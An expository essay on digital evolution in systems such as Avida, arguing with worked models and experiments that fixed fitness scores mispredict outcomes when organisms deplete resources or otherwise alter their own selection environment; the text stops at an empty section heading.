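# Why fitness is a poor predictor when digital organisms change their own selection environment

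## What does it mean for a digital organism to change what selects it?

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or simulated agents in a computer. These programs and agents are called digital organisms. Engineers use digital evolution to breed solutions to problems that are hard to solve by hand, and biologists use it for experiments that would take too long with living things. In *Avida*, a chapter on the software of the same name, Ofria and Wilke estimate that a desktop computer can take 10,000 digital organisms through 20,000 generations in a day. A similar experiment with bacteria took over a decade.

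In a genetic algorithm, a method that John Holland developed in the early 1960s, the software does the copying. Channon and Damper (2000) describe the usual procedure in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*. The programmer writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each genome. The algorithm starts with a population of random genomes, each coding for a candidate solution. It scores them all, copies the better ones while splicing and randomly altering them, and discards the worse. It then repeats the process with the new population. A candidate design for an aircraft wing, for example, does nothing to get itself copied, because the software chooses what to copy using the designer's scores.

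Other systems leave the copying to the programs. Each program contains the instructions that make its copy, and it leaves descendants if those instructions work and the copies survive among the other self-copying programs, so nobody has to score them. Steen Rasmussen made the first attempt in 1990. He adapted Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer memory, by making the copying command occasionally err so that copies varied. According to Ofria and Wilke, the programs soon began copying code into one another, until no proper self-replicator survived. They had ruined the memory, which was their only environment. A year later, Thomas Ray's Tierra prevented this by requiring a program to claim a stretch of memory before writing there. Avida came next. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) presented it as a system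 inspired by Tierra, with local interactions on a two-dimensional grid.

### How Avida works

The Avida world has a fixed number of cells, each of which can hold one organism. An organism is a short program, its genome, that runs on its own virtual processor. The processor has a little storage for numbers and a few pointers to positions in the organism's memory. The default language has 26 instructions. Any sequence of them will run, so a program still runs after a random change, though it often cannot reproduce.

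To reproduce, a program first allocates new memory. It then loops through a copy instruction, which copies its genome one instruction at a time, and finally runs a divide instruction, which splits off the copy as a new organism. With a probability that the experimenter sets, the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of the right one. Insertions and deletions can also occur at division. On a grid, Avida then puts the newborn in the parent's own cell or one of its eight neighbours; in a well-mixed world, it can use any cell. Any organism already in that cell dies. In the default set-up organisms die in no other way, so they ultimately compete for space.

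Digital organisms in Avida compete using processor time. Each organism has a number called merit that sets its share of this time, so an organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. An organism raises its merit by performing tasks. It reads in numbers, computes something from them and writes out the result. If the result matches a task on the experimenter's list, which by default contains nine logical operations, the organism earns a bonus. Avida checks only the output, so any way of computing it can evolve. The bonus takes effect when the organism divides, and parent and offspring both begin their next cycle with the new merit.

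The experimenter can also tie each task to a resource. An unlimited resource gives the same bonus however many organisms perform the task. A depletable resource has a set inflow, so each organism gets less as more of them draw on it. Performing one task can also release a by-product that another task consumes. These settings determine whether the organisms can alter the rewards they receive.

### Three things called fitness

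An organism with merit *m* that must execute *g* instructions to produce one offspring reproduces at a rate proportional to *m/g*. Suppose one organism performs no task, has merit 1 and needs 400 instructions per offspring, which gives 1/400. Another spends 40 more instructions on a task that doubles its merit, which gives 2/440, about 1.8 times the rate of the first. The extra instructions increase the rate of reproduction as long as the task raises merit by more than a tenth.

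Researchers use "fitness" for three different quantities here. One is the designer's score, the value that somebody assigns to a type or trait in advance, such as the output of the fitness function in a genetic algorithm or the bonus for a task in Avida. In the example, this score is the doubling of merit, which does not account for the 40 instructions.

Avida can measure a genome's replication rate in a test environment, where the software runs the genome apart from the population until it produces a viable offspring or runs out of time. Ofria and Wilke judge that such tests work "remarkably well in most circumstances", and experimenters rely on them to compare ancestors with descendants or to try out every single mutation of a genome. Ofria and Wilke also note that the test does not properly reflect the levels of limited resources and, because it runs one organism at a time, leaves out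 special interactions with others.

Realised fitness is the rate at which a type actually increases in its environment, measured by counting the type, waiting, and counting again. Because the second count comes after the change, realised fitness does not predict anything. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, discuss it as "kinetic fitness", a term from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. They observe that fitness defined this way is an infallible "predictor" of change, but only repeats the observation and does not explain it. The claim that fitness predicts poorly therefore applies to forecasts made from the designer's score or from a test, not to realised fitness.

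### Adapting to a criterion, and adapting to each other

In 1989, the physicist Norman Packard distinguished between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation, which helps show when forecasts based on fitness are safe. In the passage that Channon and Damper quote, adaptation is extrinsic "where evolution is governed by a specified fitness function". Intrinsic adaptation occurs "automatically", from the dynamics of many interacting subsystems that are all evolving. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, later explained that a feature that is good in one context may be bad in another, and that the context includes the surrounding population, which changes as it evolves. The population adapts partly to itself, so the criteria of success change during evolution.

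Their own model produces this with a few simple rules. Simulated bugs live on a lattice of 128 by 128 sites, where food arrives in heaps at random places. A bug uses up food to stay alive and additional food to move, and it reproduces once it has stored enough. The program doesn't define what makes a bug good, but a bug that eats leaves less food at its site for the next bug to arrive.

Many systems mix the two kinds of adaptation. Avida combines intrinsic adaptation, through competition for limited resources such as memory or processor time, with rewards imposed by the experimenter, who chooses which tasks earn processor time and can make those rewards matter more or less. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* (2001) lists Avida among the models without any high-level goal because its organisms simply compete for resources. That seems to understate the experimenter's role. By Ofria and Wilke's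 account, Chris Adami began this line of work to make organisms solve particular mathematical problems.

### Niche construction and ecological inheritance

Niche construction is biologists' term for the process by which organisms change their own or each other's selection environment. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), in *Niche Construction*, use it for the ways organisms "define, partly create, and partly destroy their own niches" through their metabolism, activities and choices. A niche in this usage is a selection environment, meaning everything outside an organism that affects its reproduction, including resources, other organisms and spatial arrangement. The change need not be an improvement, so Rasmussen's programs were also constructing their niche when they wrecked the memory they lived in.

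The idea is older than the paper. In 1959, C. H. Waddington described an "exploitive system" through which ancestors pass on altered conditions of selection, and from 1978 Lewontin argued that organisms construct their environments as well as adapt to them. Odling-Smee and colleagues concluded that one cannot describe evolution only in relation to "autonomous environments", meaning environments that change independently of the organisms.

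Ecological inheritance is the passing on of a changed environment to later generations. Odling-Smee and colleagues use three animals to show where it does and does not occur. Spiders construct a niche by building webs, and the constant presence of webs may select for further traits, such as the dummy spiders that some species build to distract birds. But each spider makes its own web, so the next generation does not inherit a changed environment. A cuckoo chooses the nest in which its chick will hatch, so the chick inherits selection pressures as well as genes. Earthworms today live in soil that many generations of ancestors altered. The evolutionary response to this soil lags behind the behaviour that changed it, so if selection on that behaviour weakened or reversed, traits that depend on the state of the soil could keep evolving in the old direction for some generations.

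Avida has a close counterpart to the earthworm's soil. When an organism lowers the level of a depletable resource and then dies, the level stays low until the inflow restores it, so the newborn that takes over the cell starts with what its predecessors left. An experimenter who tests the newborn's genome with a fresh supply removes the effect of that earlier use.

Channon and Damper describe a 1987 experiment in which Sannier and Goodman evolved simple rule-driven creatures on a grid with two food-growing areas, or farms, whose summers alternated. A farm's potential fell if the creatures had over-consumed or neglected it in the previous period. Two types of creature evolved without being specified in advance: farmers, which stayed in one area, and nomads, which circled the world to pass through each farm in its summer. When the experimenters ran groups of each type separately, they found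 that the farmers could survive alone but the nomads could not, because the farms were neglected between their visits. Testing the nomads only in isolation would therefore have missed that they did well in the mixed population.

### Environments that change by themselves

An environment can also change without any help from its inhabitants, and that poses a different and milder problem for prediction. Lewontin expressed the difference in two pairs of equations, which Fromhage and Houston set side by side. Let *O* stand for the organisms and *E* for their environment. In the first pair,

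d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*),

the organisms evolve in response to the environment, and the environment follows a law of its own. In the second pair the organisms appear in both places:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*).

The long dispute over niche construction theory is partly about whether biologists ever really believed in the first pair, but the contrast is useful for forecasting either way. Suppose that *E* covers everything outside an organism that affects its reproduction. If *E* changes by itself, as the seasons do, someone who knows *g* can work out the environment for any future date and score every type for that date without knowing which organisms will be present. If organisms help to change *E*, the environment and the mix of common types depend on each other, so the forecaster has to work them out together.

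Evolutionary biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, with a population climbing towards a peak. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, recall Lewontin's remark that when organisms alter their environment, moving across the landscape is like moving on a trampoline. They work through a case in which a pathogen evolves to escape the immune memory of its hosts. Let *P* be the pathogen's antigen type and *E* the type that the hosts' immune systems remember. The fitness of the pathogen is

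φ = *w*(1 − e^(−(*P* − *E*)²/σ²)),

where *w* is the fitness of a strain that no host has met and σ measures how far immunity to one strain protects against similar ones. Fitness is lowest when *P* equals *E*, so selection pushes the pathogen away from what the hosts remember. But the hosts then acquire memory of the new strain, *E* moves after *P*, and the pathogen climbs without ever reaching the top.

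In this model, the formula for fitness, φ, stays the same throughout and takes both the organism and the environment as inputs. Forecasts fail when they use the organism's traits alone or hold *E* at its value on the day of the test.

### The argument

A fitness function is fixed if the score it gives does not depend on who else is present or on what they have done to the environment. The argument against relying on one can now take this form:

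1. A fixed fitness function gives a type the same score whatever other types are present and whatever they have done to the environment.
2. The realised fitness of a type depends on its selection environment.
3. In some digital worlds the organisms change that environment, and the change depends on which types are common.
4. In some of those worlds the change is large enough, and uneven enough between types, to alter which type has the highest realised fitness.
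5. Therefore, in those worlds, a fixed fitness function can pick the wrong winner, even if its scores were exactly right in the environment where somebody measured them.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The third is true of Avida whenever a resource is depletable. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. If the organisms ate half the food and every type's reproduction fell by half, the environment would have changed a great deal, but the forecast of the winner would still be good. Working out the exact conditions takes mathematics, but the invented pair of organisms shows that the premise can be true. If the task draws on a depletable resource, task-performers each earn the full bonus while they are rare and reproduce 1.8 times as fast as their rivals. As they spread, more of them share the same inflow. Once the bonus has shrunk from 100 per cent to 5,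 their rate is 1.05/440, and they reproduce nearly 5 per cent more slowly than organisms that never attempt the task. The original test correctly measured the type when it was rare and had a full supply, but the type's own success ended both conditions.

The argument shows only that fixed fitness scores can fail as predictors. Experiments are needed to find out how often they fail in practice and by how much, and not every failed forecast supports the argument. Ofria and Wilke describe an Avida study in which 50 populations could earn bonuses for a complex logical operation and for eight simpler ones. The complex operation evolved in 23 of them. In three of those 23 lineages, the mutation just before the decisive one was harmful, cutting the replication rate by up to half, yet the operation was lost when the researchers undid that mutation. A forecaster relying on measured replication rates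 would have underrated those lineages just before they acquired the operation. The forecast would have been misleading because of the route that mutation took through the space of possible programs, even if no organism had altered its environment. To attribute a failure to niche construction, an experimenter has to compare runs with and without the organisms' ability to change their environment.

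Digital organisms can change what selects them in three ways. They can use up resources or create new ones, as Avida's organisms do when they deplete supplies and release by-products. They can change the competitors that others face, by becoming common themselves or by driving other types to evolve a defence. They can also change the population's spatial structure, which determines who meets whom. On Avida's grid, an offspring lands next to its parent, so a successful lineage becomes surrounded by its own relatives, whereas in a well-mixed world an offspring can land anywhere. A single birth on the grid can involve all three kinds of change, since the newborn may kill a neighbour, draw on the same supply as the other neighbours and settle beside its kin.

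## When does a fixed fitness function predict the outcome?

A fixed fitness function predicts very well if nothing the organisms do changes their relative rates of reproduction. Consider an Avida world that is full and well mixed, with unlimited rewards and no mutation. Each type reproduces at a constant rate, *u*, which serves as its fitness. Every birth kills one organism at random, so all organisms face the same death rate. That rate equals the average of *u* across the population, called the mean fitness and written φ. If *n* is a type's share of the population, then

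d*n*/d*t* = *n*(*u* − φ).

Under the replicator equation, a type spreads while its fitness is above the population mean and declines while it is below. For two types with fitnesses 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio of the fitter type to the other grows by a factor of e^(0.2*t*) over a time *t*. The fitter type therefore needs about 22 units of time to go from 10 per cent of the population to 90 per cent, and the shares at any later time can be calculated from the two fitnesses and the starting shares. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains that when fitness values are constant, selection ends once the fittest type has taken over.

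### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection": fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The proof is short if every type's fitness is constant. Mean fitness is the sum of *nu* over all types, so it changes only because the shares change:

dφ/d*t* = Σ *u* d*n*/d*t* = Σ *nu*(*u* − φ) = Σ *n*(*u* − φ)² = σ².

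The squared form follows because the deviations from the mean, weighted by share, add up to zero. The result, σ², is the variance in fitness, which cannot be negative. Mean fitness therefore never falls, and it rises as long as the types differ in fitness.

*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that the theorem changes slightly when time is counted in generations instead of continuously, with mean fitness rising each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also uses discrete steps and shows that, without mutation, only the type or types that were fittest at the start eventually remain. This prediction covers competition among existing types, and a later mutation may still produce a fitter one.

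Biologists disputed Fisher's theorem because mean fitness does not always rise. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, lets the fitness of each type depend on the numbers of all types. The change in mean fitness then has an extra part:

dφ/d*t* = σ² + Σ *n* d*u*/d*t*.

The variance still gives the effect of changes in the types' shares, while the added sum gives the effect of changes in their fitness. This sum is zero only in special cases, such as when fitness is constant. When fitness depends on encounters between types, for example, *Fitness Optimization and Evolution of Permanent Replicator Systems* (2019) finds that the theorem is correct only if the interactions are symmetric, meaning that each type affects another just as the other affects it.

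George Price and later Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness due to selection. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (Frank 2009) describes this part as the change that remains when one holds the environment constant. On that reading the theorem is always true, but it no longer predicts mean fitness, because the environment may change. Baez concludes more modestly from the mathematics that variance in fitness causes change, but not necessarily "progress".

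### When success lowers fitness

Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, built a small model in which organisms wear out whatever makes them fit. They keep the replicator equation and add a rule for fitness:

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(*u* − φ) and d*u*/d*t* = −ε*u*(*n* − φ).

Here *n* is again a type's share and *u* its fitness, but *u* now changes. The shares add up to 1 over all types and so do the fitnesses, which means that any fitness one type loses goes to the others. When a type's share is greater than φ, it depletes its resources and its fitness drops. When its share is smaller than φ, its fitness recovers. The number ε sets how strongly fitness responds to the population. At ε = 0 fitness is fixed and Fisher's theorem holds. Otherwise mean fitness changes at the rate

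dφ/d*t* = σ² − εω²,

where σ² is still the variance in fitness and ω² = Σ *u*(*n* − φ)². Heyde and Mahadevan describe ω² as the variance in occupation. It is large when the population crowds into a few types and leaves others nearly empty. Selection raises mean fitness by shifting the population towards fitter types, while depletion lowers it by making the common types less fit.

Suppose that type A makes up 0.9 of the population and has fitness 0.6, while type B makes up 0.1 and has fitness 0.4. Then

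φ = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

σ² = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036

ω² = 0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48² = 0.1536.

Mean fitness falls if ε exceeds 0.0036/0.1536, or about 0.023. A is fitter than average at any value of ε, so it keeps spreading even while mean fitness falls.

The forecast is right up to this point, since A is spreading, but it goes wrong later. With only two types, the equations make A's fitness fall whenever A holds more than half of the population, so B eventually becomes the fitter type and spreads. Once B is in the majority, the process reverses. Heyde and Mahadevan show that the shares and fitnesses follow a closed cycle, along which the sum of ε log *n* + log *u* over the types stays constant. The size of the swings can be calculated from that constant. If ε is 0.05, A peaks at about 96 per cent of the population and later falls to about 4 per cent, whereas a forecast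 from the starting fitnesses predicts that A takes over permanently.

The equations produce a cycle for every positive ε, but when the response is weak, the cycle may never happen in practice. At ε = 0.001, B would shrink to about 2 in 10¹⁹ organisms before it recovered. The model allows B to recover from this because it treats the population as very large and ignores chance. In an actual digital population, B would die out long before then, and the fixed forecast would be right unless mutation recreated B.

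With three types the cycles can become chaotic, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. When ε is very small, one type dominates nearly all the time and another occasionally replaces it. When ε is very large, the fittest type changes rapidly and the population follows slowly. Regular and chaotic oscillations occur at intermediate values of ε.

Types can also lie along a continuous trait, such as size. If every trait value starts with the same fitness, a fixed fitness function predicts that selection will do nothing. In a simulation that starts this way with ε = 0.03, the population depletes resources where it is densest, so the trait values on either side become fitter. The population then splits into two groups that move apart, each leaving depleted resources behind it. When Heyde and Mahadevan join the two ends of the trait range into a ring, the groups keep splitting. The number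 of groups fluctuates but grows on average, at a rate proportional to the square root of ε. The model assumes for simplicity that each trait value depletes only its own resources, however similar its neighbours are, but it still produces cycles, chaos and branching from depletion and recovery alone.

### Competition for one resource

Organisms can change their environment a great deal and still leave a fixed score correct. Suppose that each type grows at the rate *aR* − *d*, where *R* is the level of a shared resource, *a* measures how well the type turns the resource into growth, and *d* is its death rate. Two new types, again called A and B, compete:

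| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1.5 |
| *d* | 1 | 0.6 |
| Growth at full supply (*R* = 1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Level of *R* at which growth stops (*d*/*a*) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A does better than B in a test with a full supply, but the organisms deplete the resource as they multiply. If A is established, it holds *R* at 0.5, where a few B organisms can grow at a rate of 0.15. If B is established, it holds *R* at 0.4, where A declines at a rate of 0.2. B wins from either starting point because it can survive on less of the resource.

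The type with the lowest *d*/*a* wins, even though feedback has reversed the ranking from the test. Like the growth rate at full supply, *d*/*a* is a fixed score, since it depends only on the organism's own traits. Ecologists call it the break-even concentration and have studied it in models of the chemostat, a vessel through which nutrients flow at a steady rate. Smith and Thieme (2013), in *Chemostats and Epidemics*, trace the result to a 1977 proof by Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman for a standard form of nutrient uptake. Later proofs cover many other forms, but not yet all.

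Smith and Thieme compare the break-even concentration with the basic reproduction number, a score that epidemiologists use. It is the number of offspring or new infections that one individual produces in its lifetime when none of the supply has been used up. This number is 2 for A and 2.5 for B, which predicts the outcome correctly. It can give the wrong answer when uptake levels off at high concentrations, because a type that does well at full supply may do badly when little is left.

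Suppose an individual of type A produces 8*x*/(1 + 3*x*) offspring in its lifetime and an individual of type B produces 4*x*, where *x* is the resource level as a fraction of the full supply. At full supply, A produces 2 offspring and B produces 4, which favours B. But B needs *x* = 0.25 to replace itself, while A needs only 0.2, so A wins.

### Invasion fitness and the optimisation theorem

The outcome of the contest between A and B depended on how each would grow while rare in the environment the other had made. The growth rate of a rare newcomer in the environment that the established types have produced is called its invasion fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, write ρ(*X*, *E*) for the growth rate of a type with traits *X* in a selection environment *E*. For invasion fitness, *X* is the newcomer's traits and *E* is the environment that results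 once the established type has settled. The newcomer is too rare to alter *E*. An established type always has an invasion fitness of zero, since in the long run its numbers neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing.

Invasion fitness therefore includes the feedback that a fixed score leaves out. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks* (Govaert, Fronhofer and colleagues, 2018) notes that models based on invasion fitness usually assume mutations so rare that the community has settled before the next mutant appears. A digital population with a high mutation rate might not meet that assumption.

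Metz and colleagues asked when a function of the traits alone can do the same work. They call such a function an optimisation principle if evolution maximises it whatever set of traits is available. They proved that one exists if and only if there are a function ψ of the traits and a function φ of the environment such that

sign ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign[ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)].

Here φ measures the quality of an environment, not mean fitness as it did earlier. The sign is positive if the type grows, negative if it declines and zero if it holds steady. In the example with one resource, ψ is −*d*/*a* and φ is *R*, because *aR* − *d* is positive exactly when *R* is greater than *d*/*a*.

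*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gave an earlier version of the proof. Suppose the equation holds and type *X* is established. Its growth rate is zero, so φ(*E*) equals −ψ(*X*). A newcomer *Y* then grows exactly when ψ(*Y*) is greater than ψ(*X*), so every successful invasion raises ψ. For the converse, suppose that some score ψ correctly predicts the outcome for every possible set of types, including every pair. Define φ(*E*), the quality of the environment that *X* produces, as −ψ(*X*). The sum ψ(*Y*) + φ(*E*) is then positive exactly when *Y* can invade *X*, as the equation requires.

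Metz and colleagues' condition is that the traits must affect fitness "in an effectively monotone one-dimensional manner". "One-dimensional" means that a single number can stand for all the traits. "Monotone" means that a higher number is better in every environment that the competing types could produce. "Effectively" means that the number only has to be accurate about whether a type grows or declines, not how fast. The theorem also shows that the traits meet this condition exactly when the environment does. If organisms alter two aspects of their environment that matter differently to different types, no single number can describe the quality of the environment, and no single number can stand for the traits either.

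Having an optimisation principle is therefore "a rather special property", in the words of the 1996 paper. The growth rate in a test environment is the right score only under a narrower condition. One case that meets it is a world in which crowding adds the same death rate for every organism and has no other effect. The full Avida world with unlimited rewards is like this. As better replicators spread there, the population makes its own environment harsher, and every organism dies sooner. But the death rate rises equally for all types, so the ranking from the test still holds.

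In *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (2008), Metz and colleagues show how much the choice of score depends on the feedback. They took a standard model of the age at which animals mature and let crowding act in six different ways, such as by killing juveniles, killing adults or reducing reproduction. Each version had an optimisation principle, but there were three different principles across the six versions. The model predicted that later maturity would go with higher adult mortality in some versions and with lower adult mortality in others. Someone who knew the animals' traits perfectly but misunderstood how crowding affected them could therefore maximise the wrong quantity.

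### A second resource

Two resources are enough to make a single score impossible. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (Marsland, Cui and Mehta, 2019) gives an example in which two consumers, P and Q, compete for two resources that each regrow on their own. P grows in proportion to 0.5*R* + 0.3*S* − 1 and Q in proportion to 0.4*R* + 0.6*S* − 1, where *R* and *S* are the resource levels. Without consumers, *R* settles at 4.8 and *S* at 2.85.

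At those levels Q does better than P, with a value of about 2.6 against 2.3. But each consumer changes the mix of resources in its own way:

| Established type | Level of *R* | Level of *S* | Newcomer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.08 | 1.53 | Q: +0.35 |
| Q | 1.99 | 0.34 | P: +0.10 |

P uses *R* better, and Q uses *S* better. Each depletes the resource it uses better and leaves plenty of the other, so each can invade the other. A fixed score cannot explain both invasions, because it would have to rank Q above P for one and P above Q for the other. The two coexist, so a forecast that either would prevail would be wrong.

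A second resource has this effect only when P and Q differ in how they use and deplete the two resources. If they used both in the same proportions, a weighted sum of *R* and *S* would act as a single resource, and a break-even level would again predict the winner.

The outcome in the example is still predictable by other means. Building on a discovery by the ecologist Robert MacArthur fifty years earlier, Marsland and colleagues show that the final state minimises a function of the environment as long as the interactions are symmetric. Roughly, this means that a small increase in P must harm Q as much as the same increase in Q harms P, on some way of measuring their numbers. The function measures how far the organisms have pushed the resources away from their natural levels, and the final state is the smallest push that leaves no type able to grow. This principle predicts the fate of a community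 but can't score a type on its own, because it requires knowing how every competitor responds to the resources and how the resources regrow.

Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, describe signs that no optimisation principle exists. One is a pair of types that can each invade the other, like P and Q. Another is a pair in which neither can invade the other, so whichever arrives first stays. A third is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which Y invades X, Z invades Y and X invades Z. No score can rank three types in a circle, so a single such cycle rules out an optimisation principle, even if a score works for every other set of types.

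Fairly small differences in feedback can determine whether a fixed fitness function predicts the outcome. Gyllenberg and colleagues compare four versions of an epidemic model in which strains of a disease compete for hosts and crowding limits the number of hosts. If crowding reduces only births, the strain with the highest basic reproduction number wins. If uninfected hosts raise everyone's death rate in proportion to their number, an optimisation principle still exists, but it is no longer the basic reproduction number. If the death rate rises with the square of the number of uninfected hosts, or if infected hosts also add to the crowding, no optimisation principle exists.

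### The worst attainable world

Whenever evolution maximises a score of the traits, it also minimises the quality of the environment, as measured by φ(*E*). This follows from the proof of the optimisation theorem, in which the quality of the environment that an established type produces equals minus its score. Each successful newcomer has a higher score, so it produces a worse environment. In the example with one resource, B replaces A and the resource level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Metz and colleagues call this result a pessimisation principle, or *Verelendungsprinzip*, from the German for a descent into misery.

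They illustrate this with birds that need nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises two young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring, 150 birds compete for the 100 sites. If a type that raises three young takes over, 200 birds compete for the same sites, and a bird's chance of getting one drops from two in three to one in two. Evolution has maximised the number of young each breeding bird raises and made it harder for every bird to get a nest site. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that in such cases "in the end the worst attainable world remains", along with the types that can just cope with it.

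Evolutionary suicide occurs when selection changes a viable population so that it can no longer persist. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* includes an example in which soil microbes secrete an enzyme that breaks down soil matter into food they all share. A microbe that puts a fraction *q* of its resources into the enzyme has only 1 − *q* left for growth. In a large, well-mixed population, a mutant that makes slightly less enzyme gets the same food and grows faster. Such mutants keep replacing their predecessors until the population makes too little enzyme to feed itself and dies out.

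The score 1 − *q* correctly predicts the winner of every contest on the way to extinction, but not whether the winner will survive. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) showed that evolutionary suicide can happen even when an optimisation principle exists. Earlier studies had given the impression that it could not.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) gives a discontinuous transition to extinction, meaning a sudden population collapse, as a necessary condition for evolutionary suicide. If a population instead shrank smoothly to zero as its traits changed, its environment would be almost empty just before extinction. A mutant that could not survive in an empty environment could not invade there either, so selection would stop before the population went extinct.

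Evolutionary suicide is much better established in theory than in nature. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) identifies the earliest example as a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, in which a prey species' foraging effort evolves until the species dies out. Many other models have since produced the same effect, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that empirical researchers have paid it little attention.

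### Why optimisation often seems to work

Biologists often explain an animal's traits by assuming that evolution has maximised a simple quantity, such as how fast the animal takes in energy. If optimisation principles are so rare, these explanations ought to fail much more often than they do. Gyllenberg and colleagues call the method "basically flawed" but accept that it generally appears to work rather well.

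They answer that researchers usually measure the environment as they find it. If evolution has settled on a type that no mutant can invade, that type has the highest invasion fitness in the environment it has produced, so a researcher who looks for the best type in that environment will find the one already living there. In the example with one resource, a researcher who arrived after B had won would measure *R* = 0.4. At that level B holds steady and A declines, so B is clearly the best type. But the researcher could get the right value of *R* only because B had already won. Before the contest, when *R* was 1, the same method would have picked A.

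Such a method can explain why organisms suit the conditions they live in, but it does not predict which conditions they will produce. Gyllenberg and colleagues warn that it is therefore of little use for judging the effects of global warming or of interventions such as fishing rules.

The same two types show how an intervention can mislead. Suppose B is established, a few A organisms remain, and an experimenter starts killing organisms of both types at random, at the same extra rate of 0.8. At the measured resource level of 0.4, A would now decline at a rate of 1 and B at 0.8, so B still looks better. But with fewer organisms alive, the resource recovers. The break-even level is now 0.9 for A and about 0.93 for B, so A holds the resource just below what B needs, and B dies out.

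## What happens when organisms use up or create resources?

Avida is well suited to testing the theory because an experimenter can give the same organisms the same tasks and change only whether the rewards run out. A fixed score should work when rewards are unlimited, but it may be impossible when each task has its own depletable supply, as it was for the two consumers P and Q.

### Rewards that never run out

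In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used unlimited rewards to study how mutation and selection build a complex ability. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, a logical operation called EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. EQU compares two 32-digit binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever the digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms' only logical instruction is "nand" ("not and"), and EQU requires at least five nand operations.

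Performing an operation multiplied an organism's merit by a fixed factor, once per lifetime. The factor rose from 2 for the two easiest operations to 32 for EQU, so an organism that performed all nine multiplied its merit by 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any operations. The population ran for 100,000 updates, where an update is the time organisms take to execute an average of 30 instructions each. In the population whose history the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step towards the final dominant type. It lasted to the end of the run because mutants that lost it also lost so much merit that they died out.

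A fixed fitness function predicts evolution well when an organism's merit and copying efficiency do not depend on its neighbours. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, Walker (2012) observes that populations in such an environment converge on a single generalist, as the replicator equation predicts for constant fitness.

The fitness function could not predict whether EQU would appear. Lenski and colleagues ran another 50 populations in which EQU kept its 32-fold reward but the simpler operations had none. EQU evolved in none of them, although they produced more genotypes on average than the original populations (21.5 million against 12.2 million). EQU could still evolve without the reward for any particular simpler operation. When the researchers withdrew the rewards for one or two of these operations at a time, in all 36 possible ways, EQU evolved in 124 of 360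 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every operation was rewarded.

Like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in some lineages, this limit on forecasting comes from mutation and not from niche construction.

### How depletion favours rare types

*Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021), a review of the field, describes an early experiment of this kind that Cooper and Ofria presented in 2002. They tied tasks in Avida to resources that organisms could deplete. Stable communities of several types evolved, whereas unlimited rewards had only made some types fitter than others. A fixed fitness function would have wrongly predicted a single winner.

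The formula in Walker's later experiments shows how the effect arises. Each resource flows at a constant rate into a shared pool, and 1 per cent of the pool drains away per update. An organism that performs the task takes 0.25 per cent of the pool, up to a limit of one unit. If it takes *A* units, its merit is multiplied by 2^(*VA*), where *V* measures the difficulty of the task. EQU has *V* = 5, so a full unit multiplies merit by 32, as in the experiment with unlimited rewards.

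Suppose that 100 units flow in per update. Walker's populations of 3,600 organisms typically went through about 27,500 generations in 100,000 updates, which comes to roughly 1,000 lifetimes per update. If a share *p* of the organisms perform EQU once in their lives, the resource settles at the level *R* where inflow equals drainage plus use:

100 = 0.01*R* + 1,000*p* × 0.0025*R*.

This holds while *R* is below 400. Above that level each user takes the maximum of one unit. The reward for EQU then depends on how many organisms perform it:

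| Share performing EQU | Level of the resource | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 32 |
| 25% | 157 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 79 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 40 | 1.4 |

Biologists call this pattern negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness falls as the type becomes more common.

An organism that performs every task does not necessarily outcompete all the others. If every organism performs NOT, one of the two easiest operations, NOT multiplies merit by only 1.07 instead of 2, which may not make up for the time it takes. Organisms that drop it and specialise in other tasks can then gain an advantage.

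### From one ancestor to six species

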